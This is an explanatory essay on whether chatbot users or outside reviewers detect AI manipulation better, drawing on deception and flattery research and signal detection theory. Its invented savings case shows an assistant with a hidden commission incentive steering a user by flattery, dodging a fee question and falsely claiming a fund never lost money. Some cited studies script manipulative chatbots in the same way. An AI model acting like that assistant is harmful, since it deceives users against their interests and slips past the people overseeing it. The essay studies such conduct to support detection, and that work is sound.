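# Users and Outside Reviewers as Detectors of AI Manipulation

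## Two kinds of detector and how to compare them

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its aim. It can occur in ordinary conversations about money, health or work, and two kinds of detector might catch it. The participant is the person in the conversation, called the user when the other party is an AI system. The detached auditor is a person or AI model that did not take part and judges the conversation from its record. Companies that run chatbots use both. Users rate replies and send complaints, while reviewers or automated classifiers read samples of past chats. How far overseers of AI can rely on users' reports depends on what users can notice during the conversation. This is hard to determine because experiments rarely give participants and auditors the same task.

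In an invented case, Dana has £8,000 and asks the assistant on a price-comparison site whether to keep it in a savings account or move it into an investment fund. The company behind the site earns a commission on the fund and has instructed the assistant to favour it without mentioning this. The assistant compliments Dana on thinking ahead. It gives the savings account half a sentence and the fund a paragraph, adding that the fund has never had a losing year. When Dana asks about fees, it praises the question, replies that they are competitive and suggests starting with half the money. Dana is working out what to ask next and worrying about the roof, which she hasn't mentioned and needs to replace in the spring. She finds the assistant friendly and a little keen, and she moves £4,000 into the fund.

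The next day, a reviewer spends a few minutes reading the chat twice. On the second reading, the reviewer notices that the fee question was never answered with a number, and that each compliment comes just before a push towards the fund. A quick search shows that the fund lost money in 2022. But the reviewer doesn't know about the roof, so cannot see how badly the advice suited Dana. The reviewer also cannot ask whether the site earned anything from the sale, as Dana could have at any point during the chat.

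### What counts as manipulation, and how anyone would know

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used to influence someone. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can weigh, while manipulation bypasses or impairs their ability to reason. If the assistant had recommended the fund openly and with true figures, that would have been persuasion, even if Dana had then chosen badly.

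Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: the system's incentive to influence people, its intent, the covertness of the influence and the harm it does. They think covertness is probably a prerequisite. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they reject it. Taken strictly, this is awkward for any study of detection, because the assistant's influence would stop counting as manipulation once the user noticed it. It is simpler to judge the attempt, so that the assistant's conduct counts as manipulative whether or not Dana notices.

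AI manipulation here covers deception, covert persuasion and harmful sycophancy. Each needs its own kind of ground truth, an independent answer to score the detector against.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. It doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can list real recent crashes. A false statement also isn't enough to show deception, since the assistant might just be wrong about the fund. Ground truth for deception therefore requires both the facts and some evidence of what the system was trying to do, such as its instructions.

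Covert persuasion means steering someone's beliefs or choices towards an aim that the persuader conceals. Every sentence can be true, so the transcript may not contain the proof. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the hidden aim themselves. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave chatbots hidden incentives, such as making a sale or deepening the user's dependence, and had people check a subset of chats to confirm that the model pursued those incentives. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, required their agent to commit to a plan before each reply, with at most one tactic and one incentive, and took their labels from the plan.

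They had tried labelling replies from the text. Two of the researchers independently annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's kappa against their labels was between 0.01 and 0.11. Labels based on an agent's plan can also be wrong, since an agent can plan to flatter and then write something harmless. Still, the pilot is a reason to be wary of studies that treat a reader's verdict as the truth. If a study uses auditors' verdicts as the correct answers, it cannot show that auditors detect manipulation better than users do.

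Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts warrant. The ground truth is what the facts do warrant, which for a quiz question is given by the answer key. For an essay or a quarrel with a sister, researchers have to rely on the judgement of people with no stake in it, or on a consistency test, in which they ask again with the user's stated opinion reversed and see whether the answer reverses too. Whether the excess does harm is a separate question. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought out affirming replies. Dana's compliments would be harmless on their own, but what follows each one makes them a means of influence.

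Belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief from before a conversation to after it, is something anyone can collect, but it measures only influence, and identifying manipulation requires a separate label. Good evidence also shifts beliefs, and manipulation often fails. In the public-policy chats that Akbulut and colleagues ran, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when the prompt told it to, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave it only a covert goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people's beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues ran several existing automated manipulation detectors over 1,035 conversations, and only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief shift.

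### Four differences between participant and auditor

When a user and an auditor disagree about a chat, the disagreement could have at least four causes, and most experiments vary several of them at once.

One difference is cognitive load, the demand other tasks make on limited attention. Unlike the reviewer, Dana has to plan her next message as well as read. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their warning interface, which listed the agent's tactics in a panel beside the chat, with 12 people. The participants rarely used the panel, described it as overwhelming, and often just carried on talking.

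Personal involvement also matters, though it could help or hinder detection. Being flattered may make Dana less suspicious, but the financial loss is also hers, which may make her more suspicious. One user quoted by Noshin and colleagues was relying on ChatGPT for a startup and so gave it weak business ideas to see whether it would object, but it endorsed them all.

Unlike most users, auditors also generally know that they are looking for manipulation. This forewarning might help people notice more manipulation, or it might only make them readier to report it. Carroll and colleagues caution that merely asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour can incline them to agree that it did.

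Participants and auditors each have advantages in access to information. The participant knows their own circumstances and can ask questions, while the auditor can see and reread the whole record. The users in the study by Noshin and colleagues made good use of theirs. They tested replies against what they already knew, watched for answers that changed with the framing of the question and compared the chatbot with other sources. Research on lying has produced methods for both roles. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that strategic interviewing needs a live exchange while content analysis needs someone to score a transcript, and puts accuracy with such aids at around 70%. Unaided judges do poorly and show a truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than they are.

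*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) shows how hard these differences are to separate. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script. The script called for a "dark pattern", such as hollow praise or a slanted description of two hotels, at 10 of the 28 turns. Participants could flag any message, and 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative turns. Two of the researchers separately coded a random sample of 150 turns without seeing the script. Each picked out 45 of the 51 manipulative turns and wrongly flagged 2 of the 99 neutral ones.

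The users seem to have done far worse than the coders, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The coders had a codebook, had no trip to plan, and had to judge every turn, whereas participants had to choose to press a button. The coders also saw less of the conversation, since they were shown each reply with only the user message before it. The experiment partly isolates the effect of knowing what to look for. Two groups of participants read a briefing on the five dark patterns before they started, and their median flagging rate was still zero. A briefing alone therefore does not close the gap, and the rest must come from some mixture of load, involvement, the coders' greater expertise and the optional button.

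### Sensitivity and response bias

A detector can catch more manipulation by seeing better or by raising the alarm more freely. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. It supposes that every conversation leaves the detector with some degree of suspicion, that manipulative conversations leave more on average, and that the detector raises a flag whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of manipulative conversations that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of innocent ones that it flags by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, who list lie detection among the theory's uses, give the formulas:

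d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion that manipulative conversations arouse and the average that innocent ones arouse. When d' is 0, the detector cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is how far the threshold for flagging is from the midpoint between those averages. It is positive when the detector is reluctant to flag and negative when it flags readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models deciding when to act.

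Suppose a participant flags 35% of manipulative chats and 10% of innocent ones. Then z(0.35) is −0.385 and z(0.10) is −1.282, and the difference between them, d', is about 0.90. Suppose an auditor flags 60% of the manipulative chats and 27% of the innocent ones. The z-scores are then 0.253 and −0.613, and d' is about 0.87.

| Detector | H | F | d' | c | Correct verdicts, if half the chats are manipulative |
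|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 62.5% |
| Auditor | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 66.5% |

The auditor catches far more of the manipulative chats than the participant does, but is no better at telling them from innocent ones. Nearly all of the difference is in the threshold, c. With the same sensitivity but the auditor's threshold, the participant would flag about 61% of the manipulative chats and 27% of the innocent ones, almost exactly the auditor's rates. The percentage of correct verdicts, in the last column, is a poor measure of discrimination because the auditor's lead on it comes from the threshold alone.

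An overseer can shift a detector's threshold by changing the instructions or making the flag button easier to press, but improving sensitivity takes something else, such as more information or more attention. Forewarning probably acts mostly on the threshold (c) and access to information mostly on sensitivity (d'), but that is a guess until a study measures both. Two detectors with the same d' can still catch different chats, so a second one is worth having if it catches manipulation that the first misses. For example, Dana could have objected that the advice ignored her roof, and the reviewer could object that the fund's record was false.

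These measures have limits. The formula for d' assumes that suspicion is normally distributed and equally spread for both kinds of conversation, which Stanislaw and Todorov note can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite z. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, handled this with a standard correction, adding half a case to the hits and false alarms and one to each total. The correction allows d' to be calculated, but it cannot recover what a silent user thought. If a study reports only how many manipulative chats people caught, with no innocent chats for comparison, d' can't be calculated at all.

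### Noticing, resisting and reporting

Dana could have noticed that the assistant was pushing the fund, resisted by leaving her money where it was, or reported the assistant by complaining to the site. Noticing means judging that manipulation is going on, resisting means not shifting toward what the manipulator wants, and reporting means sending a user report, which is a signal such as a rating, a flag or a complaint. People do each of these without the others, so a measure of one is weak evidence about the rest.

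Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured flags and compliance separately. Participants flagged sycophantic turns 4.0% of the time and went along with the suggestion that came with the praise 77.0% of the time. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories and feelings 14.0% of the time, but still complied 73.3% of the time. Dismissible pop-up warnings during the chat reduced overall compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, yet flagging stayed rare and self-reported awareness did not differ significantly between groups. By contrast, in a shopping experiment the same researchers cite, participants who correctly identified the assistant's steering often chose the promoted product anyway.

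Smith and colleagues measured resistance to manipulation among 488 people seeking advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw its tactics labelled as they chatted shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that goal than those who saw no labels. This large effect shows how people respond when software points out the tactics, but it is little evidence of what they would have spotted alone.

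A user may notice manipulation and not bother to complain, or may give a low rating because the reply was too long. Both weaken the link between the manipulation that occurs and the reports that overseers receive. Auditors have no such gap between noticing and reporting, because their whole task is to give a verdict, and they have nothing to resist because the manipulation isn't aimed at them. Comparing users' voluntary flags with auditors' compulsory verdicts therefore compares reporting with noticing. To compare noticing alone, a study would have to ask both groups the same yes-or-no question about innocent chats as well as manipulative ones. The false-alarm rate on the innocent chats would then show how ready each group is to say yes.

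## Lie detection between people: conversation partners against observers

For decades, researchers have asked people to lie and compared how well their conversation partners and outside observers detect the lies. The researchers know which statements are lies, include honest ones for comparison, and can ask for the same verdict from the conversation partner and from someone watching a recording. Studies of chatbots often lack all three of these features.

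In *Interpersonal deception* (Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker, 1991), interviewers talked to people who either told them the truth or deceived them, and 50 observers each watched recordings of two interviews. The interviewers believed more of what they heard than the observers did and were less accurate at detecting deception. The researchers had predicted both results, reasoning that running a conversation takes up attention that an observer can use for judging.

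The researchers also looked at which behaviour each group relied on. When they said nothing about deception, the observers used more accurate cues than the interviewers did. When they told both groups that some people were lying, the interviewers turned to misleading facial cues and the observers to misleading vocal ones.

Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, also found that people in the conversation judged the other person's performance more leniently than observers did and were less accurate. This evidence probably overlaps with that of Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), who mention in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* that Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon had already used the experiment reported there to compare participants with observers.

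Lower accuracy alone also does not show whether the participants had less sensitivity than the observers or simply trusted more.

### Interpersonal deception theory

The central claim of Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory is that lying in a live conversation works differently from lying to an audience, usually to the liar's advantage.

Part of the reason is that a listener in a conversation has to follow what the other person is saying, plan a reply, decide when to speak and keep the talk moving. That leaves less attention for judging whether the story is true. Experiments with sales pitches test this more directly by giving people a second task while they judge the seller's motive.

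Conversation also builds rapport. According to Burgoon and colleagues, two people who talk start to match each other's rhythm, feel more alike and come to trust each other. Under the theory, this should make the listener slower to suspect a lie and more willing to explain a suspicion away.

Listeners who start to doubt a story tend to show it, and a liar who is watching them can then add a detail or act more relaxed. Listeners may even help by filling gaps in the story with plausible explanations of their own. A liar may begin stiffly but should become more convincing as the conversation goes on. Buller, Comstock and colleagues, in *The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers*, found some support for this in 148 experimental interactions. Asking liars for more information did not improve detection. The researchers suggest that the extra questions signalled doubt and that the liars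 responded by controlling their demeanour.

In signal detection terms, divided attention should lower a participant's sensitivity, while rapport should raise the participant's threshold for calling something a lie. Feedback improves the lie itself. An observer who later watches the recording sees the improved lie too, so comparing participants with observers cannot measure the effect of feedback. Researchers have to vary the conversation to test it.

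Burgoon and colleagues compared dialogue with monologue. They recruited 64 students and paired half with a friend and half with a stranger. One person in each pair spoke about topics such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had done. The speaker answered truthfully on two of the topics and lied outright, left things out or was vague on two others. In the dialogue condition the listener could ask questions and comment, and in the monologue condition the listener stayed silent. The listeners did not know that the researchers had asked for any lies. Afterwards, speakers and listeners each rated the truthfulness of the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted the difference between the two ratings as the listener's error.

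The abstract says that dialogue made detection less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The two effects on accuracy that involved dialogue had p-values of .077 and .093, both above the conventional .05 threshold. Speakers may also have lied less boldly in dialogue. By their own ratings, their truthful and deceptive answers were 6.05 points apart in dialogue and 7.65 in monologue, although chance could explain that difference too (p = .12).

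The accuracy measure adds to the uncertainty. Speakers rated their truthful answers 9.62 on average and their deceptive ones 2.35. Averaged over both conditions, listeners were off by about 2.0 points on the truthful answers and 5.2 on the deceptive ones. A listener who paid no attention and rated every answer 7.6 would have made almost the same errors. Real listeners varied, and some may have sensed some of the deception, but this kind of error score cannot separate poor discrimination from a general readiness to believe.

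The experiment gives better evidence that dialogue helps liars perform. Listeners used a seven-point scale to rate how clearly, completely and fluently the speakers answered. In dialogue, lies and truths scored almost the same (5.26 and 5.27), while in monologue lies scored lower than truths (4.57 and 5.03). Being able to respond to a listener seems to have removed the signs of strain that lying otherwise produced, though the effect on detection remains unproven.

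### How large the difference is

The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) draws on much more evidence, with 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges assessed strangers on the spot, without training or equipment. On average they classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which reflects the truth bias. The average d' was 0.24, so the typical judge could barely tell truths from lies.

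Eleven of the studies varied whether the speaker was talking to the judge or to someone else. In these studies, conversation partners were no worse than onlookers at telling lies from truths. Partners rated truths as more honest than lies by 0.286 standard deviations and onlookers by 0.209, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the five studies that measured trust, partners found speakers more truthful than onlookers did by 0.26 standard deviations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

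The result looks less favourable to partners when Bond and DePaulo compare across experiments. Partners called 65.3% of statements true and were right 52.3% of the time, while onlookers called 55.5% true and were right 54.1% of the time. If half of the statements were lies, as in most of these experiments, partners caught about 37% of the lies and onlookers about 49%. Most of that gap arises because partners were less ready to call a statement a lie. If they had been as ready as onlookers, with no change in their ability to tell lies from truths, they would have caught about 47%.

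The controlled comparisons deserve more weight, because experiments that put the judge in the conversation may differ from the others in many other ways, such as the kind of lie or the length of the exchange. DePaulo was not neutral, having earlier criticised interpersonal deception theory in print. But the pooled results support the theory on trust, and give little support to the idea that participants are much worse than observers at telling lies from truths. The single experiments from 1991 and 2003 are therefore weak evidence that taking part in a conversation makes people blind to deception.

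Bond and DePaulo offer a social explanation for the extra trust. Calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, and people are reluctant to imply that about someone they have been talking to. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) similarly note that in everyday life, an immediate accusation can damage the accuser's own reputation, particularly if it is mistaken. If the truth bias comes mainly from this reluctance, it may be weaker with a chatbot, which a user can accuse with little social risk. The part of the bias that comes from rapport could remain, since people can warm to a chatbot as well.

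Reviewers of AI conversations usually work from text, and the experiments in the meta-analysis that varied the medium suggest that they lose little accuracy by doing so. People reading transcripts told lies from truths about as well as people who could hear the speaker, and better than people watching silent video. They were also more sceptical than people who could both see and hear the speaker. Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies were no more accurate than other people when both groups judged the same statements.

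In the controlled comparisons, judges who had seen or heard a speaker beforehand were right about whether the speaker was lying 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who had not. Across experiments, though, judges who were familiar with a speaker's manner also tended to believe them more. Someone who talks to the same person every day could therefore become slightly better at detecting that person's lies but less inclined to suspect them.

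### Belief as the default

In all of these experiments, someone asks the judge for a verdict, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people normally accept what they hear without considering whether it is true, and start to wonder only when something prompts them. On this view, a participant who misses a lie has often never considered whether the statement was true, rather than misjudged the evidence.

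Earlier studies found that people seldom judge honesty in typical lie-detection experiments unless the researcher prompts them. In *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, Clare (2014) proposed that having something at stake might be one trigger for such judgments in daily life. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged about 56% of statements true, and they suspect that people are even more trusting outside the laboratory. This may help explain why most users in *AI Watchdog* never flagged a manipulative turn.

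The truth default also affects what an accuracy figure means. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focuses on the truth bias, the veracity effect (people judge truths more accurately than lies), and the near-universal practice of making half of the statements lies.

The original averages are enough to show why that practice matters. If people recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy is:

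accuracy = 0.61 × (share of truths) + 0.47 × (share of lies)

With an even mix of true statements and lies, this gives an accuracy of 54%. Accuracy would be about 60% if nine statements in ten were true and about 48% if nine in ten were lies, even though the judge's ability is the same in each case. This calculation assumes that people don't become more suspicious where lying is common, but Bond and DePaulo think they probably do.

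Believing people is sensible in everyday life because most statements are honest. But when manipulation is rare, a user who trusts nearly everything will judge nearly every conversation correctly and still miss most of the manipulative ones. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would mistake that user for an excellent detector.

### Whether good questions help

Participants in a conversation can ask questions, but most experiments have removed that advantage. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), a doctoral thesis at Göteborg University, reviews several comparisons of interviewers with observers, including the 1991 experiment and later work by Feeley and deTurck and by Granhag and Strömwall. The observers were at least as accurate as the interviewers and sometimes more so. But the interviewers were students following a script, so they could not follow up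 on anything that struck them as odd.

In 2004 Hartwig and three co-authors tested lie detection with unscripted questioning. They recruited 30 Swedish police officers with an average of almost 22 years' experience, and 30 students, some of whom had taken part in a mock drug deal. Each officer read a case file, questioned one student freely and watched a recording of a colleague questioning another. The officers were right in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) in each role, so they were equally accurate whether they asked the questions or only watched. However, with only 30 judgments in each role, the true accuracy could lie between about 39% and 73%, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

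People detect lies more accurately when they ask questions that liars and honest people will answer differently. *Diagnostic Utility* (Blair, Clare and Levine, 2013) reports six studies of this idea. With well-chosen questions, both students and experienced judges reached more than 70% accuracy. Subtly different questions pushed accuracy below chance, which could happen, for instance, if a question made honest people sound evasive.

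Lie detection studies often use a cheating game, described by the National Communication Association, to elicit lies. Participants get a chance to cheat while working with a partner who is secretly helping the researchers. An interviewer then asks them whether they cheated. About a third of the cheaters confess, depending on the questions, and the rest lie with good reason to fear trouble if caught. The researchers use recordings of the interviews to test whether other people can tell who is lying. Viewers have nothing to detect when a cheater confesses, so if a study counts confessions, its accuracy figure partly reflects the interviewer's skill at getting them.

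Hartwig's method relies on evidence the interviewer holds. In one of the thesis experiments, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others handled it innocently. The interviewer knew of fingerprints on the briefcase and witnesses who placed the suspect in the shop. When the interviewer revealed this at the start, guilty suspects built their stories around it. When the interviewer held it back until the end, innocent suspects usually mentioned the shop and the briefcase unprompted, while guilty ones tended to omit or deny them. People who watched the late-disclosure interviews were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 42% for early-disclosure interviews.

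Hartwig and colleagues gave 41 police trainees about three hours of instruction in how to question suspects without revealing the evidence against them. These trainees let the suspect talk freely, then asked specific questions about the evidence. If a suspect's fingerprints were on a briefcase, for example, the trainee might ask whether the suspect had seen or touched one. Another 41 trainees without this instruction questioned suspects however they liked. The trained group correctly judged whether suspects were lying 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group.

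Measuring accuracy separately for truths and lies shows what kind of improvement this was. The table's d' and c values are calculated from the published percentages. Bond and DePaulo's figures are averages across different experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Judges | Source | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partners | Bond and DePaulo | 37% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
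| Outside observers | Bond and DePaulo | 49% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Untrained interrogators | Hartwig | 55% | 43% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Trained interrogators | Hartwig | 86% | 15% | 2.10 | −0.02 |

Training raised the interrogators' sensitivity about sevenfold and barely changed their threshold. Trained interrogators also accused fewer innocent people, so they had not become more suspicious in general. They had given the liars a chance to contradict something checkable, and the liars did not anticipate this. Of the liars they questioned, 42% expected to be believed, but only 14% were.

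Bond and DePaulo warn that high detection rates in single experiments are usually flukes of small samples. A gap of 35 correct verdicts to 23, out of 41 each, is unlikely to be luck, but the mock crime suited the method unusually well. The interrogators had solid evidence that the suspects didn't know about, and one specific event to ask about. The trainees also knew from the start that they would have to judge whether the suspect was lying.

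So a participant who questions well can more than make up for the handicap, at least when they have some independent knowledge and already have a reason to test the other person. Ordinary chatbot users often have neither. Dana, in the invented savings case, could have looked up the fund's results and then asked the assistant whether the fund had ever lost money, but she would have thought of this only if she already suspected the assistant. Turing tests and AI debates examine whether such questions expose AI systems as they expose people.

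Good questioning also helps the outside reviewer. The people who did better with late disclosure had only watched recordings. *Case–relevant vs. case–irrelevant questioning in experimental lie detection* (1997) similarly found that observers judged deception more accurately after watching a baseline interview about the case than after watching one about something else. A participant who gets a chatbot to commit to a checkable claim has therefore produced evidence that an auditor can use, even if the participant never checks the claim.

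According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people outside the laboratory discover most lies through physical evidence or other people's information, which often reaches them days, weeks or months later. When they describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. Outside knowledge also helps against fraud. Among people who nearly fell for a scam, knowing something about fraud helped them escape in about half of the cases, and actual victims thought that looking for more information or paying closer attention might have saved them. Participants and observers cannot look anything up in an experiment that demands an immediate verdict, but a reviewer who reads a conversation the next day can, and so can a user who goes back to it.

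## Sales pitches and flattery: what targets miss and onlookers see

A salesperson who says that a jacket suits a customer may well be right, but the customer still has to judge why the salesperson said it and how much weight to give it. Experiments on selling and flattery study that judgement. They resemble Dana's chat more than experiments on lying do, because her assistant relied mostly on compliments and emphasis and told only one checkable falsehood.

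*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people cope with attempts to influence them. The target of such an attempt draws on knowledge of the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. Dana would need to know something about funds and how price-comparison sites make money, and that praising a question can be a way to avoid answering it. *Taking the Target's Perspective* (Kirmani and Campbell) reports that children begin to consider hidden motives at around 11 and that adults keep learning. Someone who hears several salespeople stress how much they have in common with their customers may come to see this as a tactic.

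Kirmani and Campbell note that people tend to think they are harder to persuade than their peers, so they may not apply what they have learned about a tactic to themselves. Kirmani and Campbell also stress that the model makes no assumption about whether a target's suspicions are correct. An experiment based on it can therefore show that people became suspicious without showing that their suspicions were correct.

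### Busy customers and unbusy onlookers

The same two researchers, Campbell and Kirmani, had earlier tested when people use persuasion knowledge. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) compared how sincere a salesperson seemed to targets and to observers. It treated the targets as busy, or under cognitive load, and the observers as free to concentrate.

They also varied how easily a selling motive came to mind. Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes scenarios in which the salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it, when there was no longer a sale to win. When the motive was obvious, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge and were sceptical. When it was less obvious and people had to work it out for themselves, the busy targets used that knowledge less and found the salesperson more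 sincere than the observers did.

A reminder could narrow the gap between what targets and onlookers notice. According to Chen Xing's notes, busy targets became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had already brought persuasion motives to mind. Reminding people of persuasion tactics in general did not have this effect. That may help explain why, in *AI Watchdog*, a briefing on five dark patterns left users' median flagging rate at zero. The briefing described tactics, and a reminder of who stood to gain might have worked better. The comparison is loose, though, because the first study measured perceived sincerity and *AI Watchdog* counted button presses.

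Busy targets and unbusy observers differ in role as well as in attention. Targets receive the compliment and may believe it because it is pleasant to believe. If vanity were the whole explanation, targets should also have been more trusting than observers when the motive was obvious, and they weren't. But vanity may sway people only when the facts are ambiguous, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment can isolate the effect of attention by making everyone an observer and giving some of them an extra task.

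### A first impression and its correction

In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) chose not to directly compare people in a conversation with people watching it, because the two groups would differ in involvement as well as in cognitive load.

On their account, people who see someone act quickly form an impression of that person's character, then correct it for the circumstances. The first step is nearly automatic, but the second takes attention. A customer might immediately think of a salesperson "she's friendly", and only then "but she earns commission". According to Campbell and Kirmani, people use persuasion knowledge in the second step.

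In the first experiment, 47 students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. Half of the students read subtitles saying that in those five clips she was discussing topics that would make most people nervous, such as her sexual fantasies or a public humiliation. The other students read that she was discussing topics such as fashion and travel. Some students in each group also had to memorise the topics. Afterwards everyone rated how anxious she was as a person, on a 13-point scale.

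Students without the memory task took the topics into account, giving her an average rating of 7.79 when the topics were embarrassing and 10.31 when they were mundane. Students who were memorising the topics gave her averages of 8.88 and 9.28, which are statistically indistinguishable. Yet the memorisers recalled the topics better than the others did, so they had the explanation for her nerves in mind but didn't use it. Similarly, Dana may know that comparison sites earn commission and still not apply that knowledge to the paragraph she is reading.

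The second experiment used a mental load closer to that of conversation. Students listened to a man reading a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had chosen his side. Some expected to write and read out a speech afterwards, though the researchers told them to concentrate on listening for now. The students then rated the man's real opinion on another 13-point scale. Ratings for the two speeches differed by 3.3 points among students with nothing to prepare and by 6.4 points among those expecting to speak, who therefore took the speech much more at face value. Both groups were equally certain of their judgements, which suggests that people may not sense when a load has made their judgement worse.

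These were small experiments, and the key result in the first barely reached statistical significance. *Thinking Backward* (Gilbert and Osborne, 1989) found the same effect much more clearly with 40 students and a different mental load, remembering an eight-digit number. The account also fits a gap in research on persuasion knowledge. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) argues that the field still needs theory to explain the effects it has observed, and suggests drawing on theories that distinguish two kinds of mental processing.

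### Wanting to believe the compliment

Targets of flattery also have a reason not to question their first impression. *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) compared how targets and onlookers judge an ingratiator, someone who tries to win another person's favour. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation slightly improved evaluations of people's performance and had a larger effect on how much others liked them. How well it worked depended on whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker, and on how transparent the attempt was.

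*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites 2002 work by the social psychologist Roos Vonk for the view that people judge their flatterers favourably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate and they see little reason to look for a motive. Onlookers don't get the pleasure of being praised and are more likely to ask what the flatterer wants.

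Self-regard and cognitive load can act together, but they call for different remedies. More time and attention should help a target who is merely busy more than one who doesn't want to look further.

In a study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, published in 2010, people read a leaflet in which a store flattered its readers. They consciously discounted the flattery but kept a favourable gut reaction, or implicit attitude, according to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. When offered a choice of coupons, 54% of those who chose straight after seeing the leaflet took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose after a delay, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). Learning that the store had high prices or a narrow range lowered people's stated opinion of it but did not change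 their gut reaction.

Having people write about one of their own good qualities before they read the flattery counteracted its effect. This supports the self-regard explanation, since people who already felt good about themselves needed the compliment less. It also complicates the use of ratings to detect sycophancy, because a user could sincerely mark a chatbot down for flattery and still come to favour whatever it had recommended.

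Some targets are less receptive. The study *Poisoned Praise* found that people in positions of power can discount a subordinate's compliments and think worse of the subordinate for offering them.

Onlookers can be too quick to decide that a target has noticed nothing. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with a total of 4,612 participants, on how people see leaders who do favours for flatterers. In one, described in PsyPost's *Flattery can harm leaders' reputations and their organization*, 181 academics read about a PhD student who flattered a senior academic at a conference and then asked for a favour. Across the studies, observers often concluded that leaders who granted such favours had naively fallen for the flattery. But the researchers point out that a leader may see what the flatterer wants and grant the favour anyway.

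Those observers inferred what the leader had noticed from what the leader did. A reviewer could make the same mistake with Dana, who found the assistant a little keen but agreed to invest £4,000 and typed nothing that revealed her impression.

### Whether the suspicious onlooker is right

Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, and there is no correct rating to check those judgements against. Their result could even favour the targets. If flattery before a purchase is manipulative and flattery afterwards is innocent, because the salesperson has nothing left to gain, then targets and observers were about equally good at detecting manipulative flattery, but observers more often mistook innocent flattery for manipulation.

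In a hypothetical case, both groups suspect 70% of the early compliments, while observers suspect 50% of the late ones and targets only 30%. If the early compliments are calculated and the late ones sincere, d' is 0.52 for observers and 1.05 for targets, so the less suspicious group is the better detector. If the late compliments are calculated too, perhaps to bring the customer back, the observers are right to suspect them and the targets are missing something. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is correct, because the researchers varied how obvious a motive was and did not establish whether the salesperson had one.

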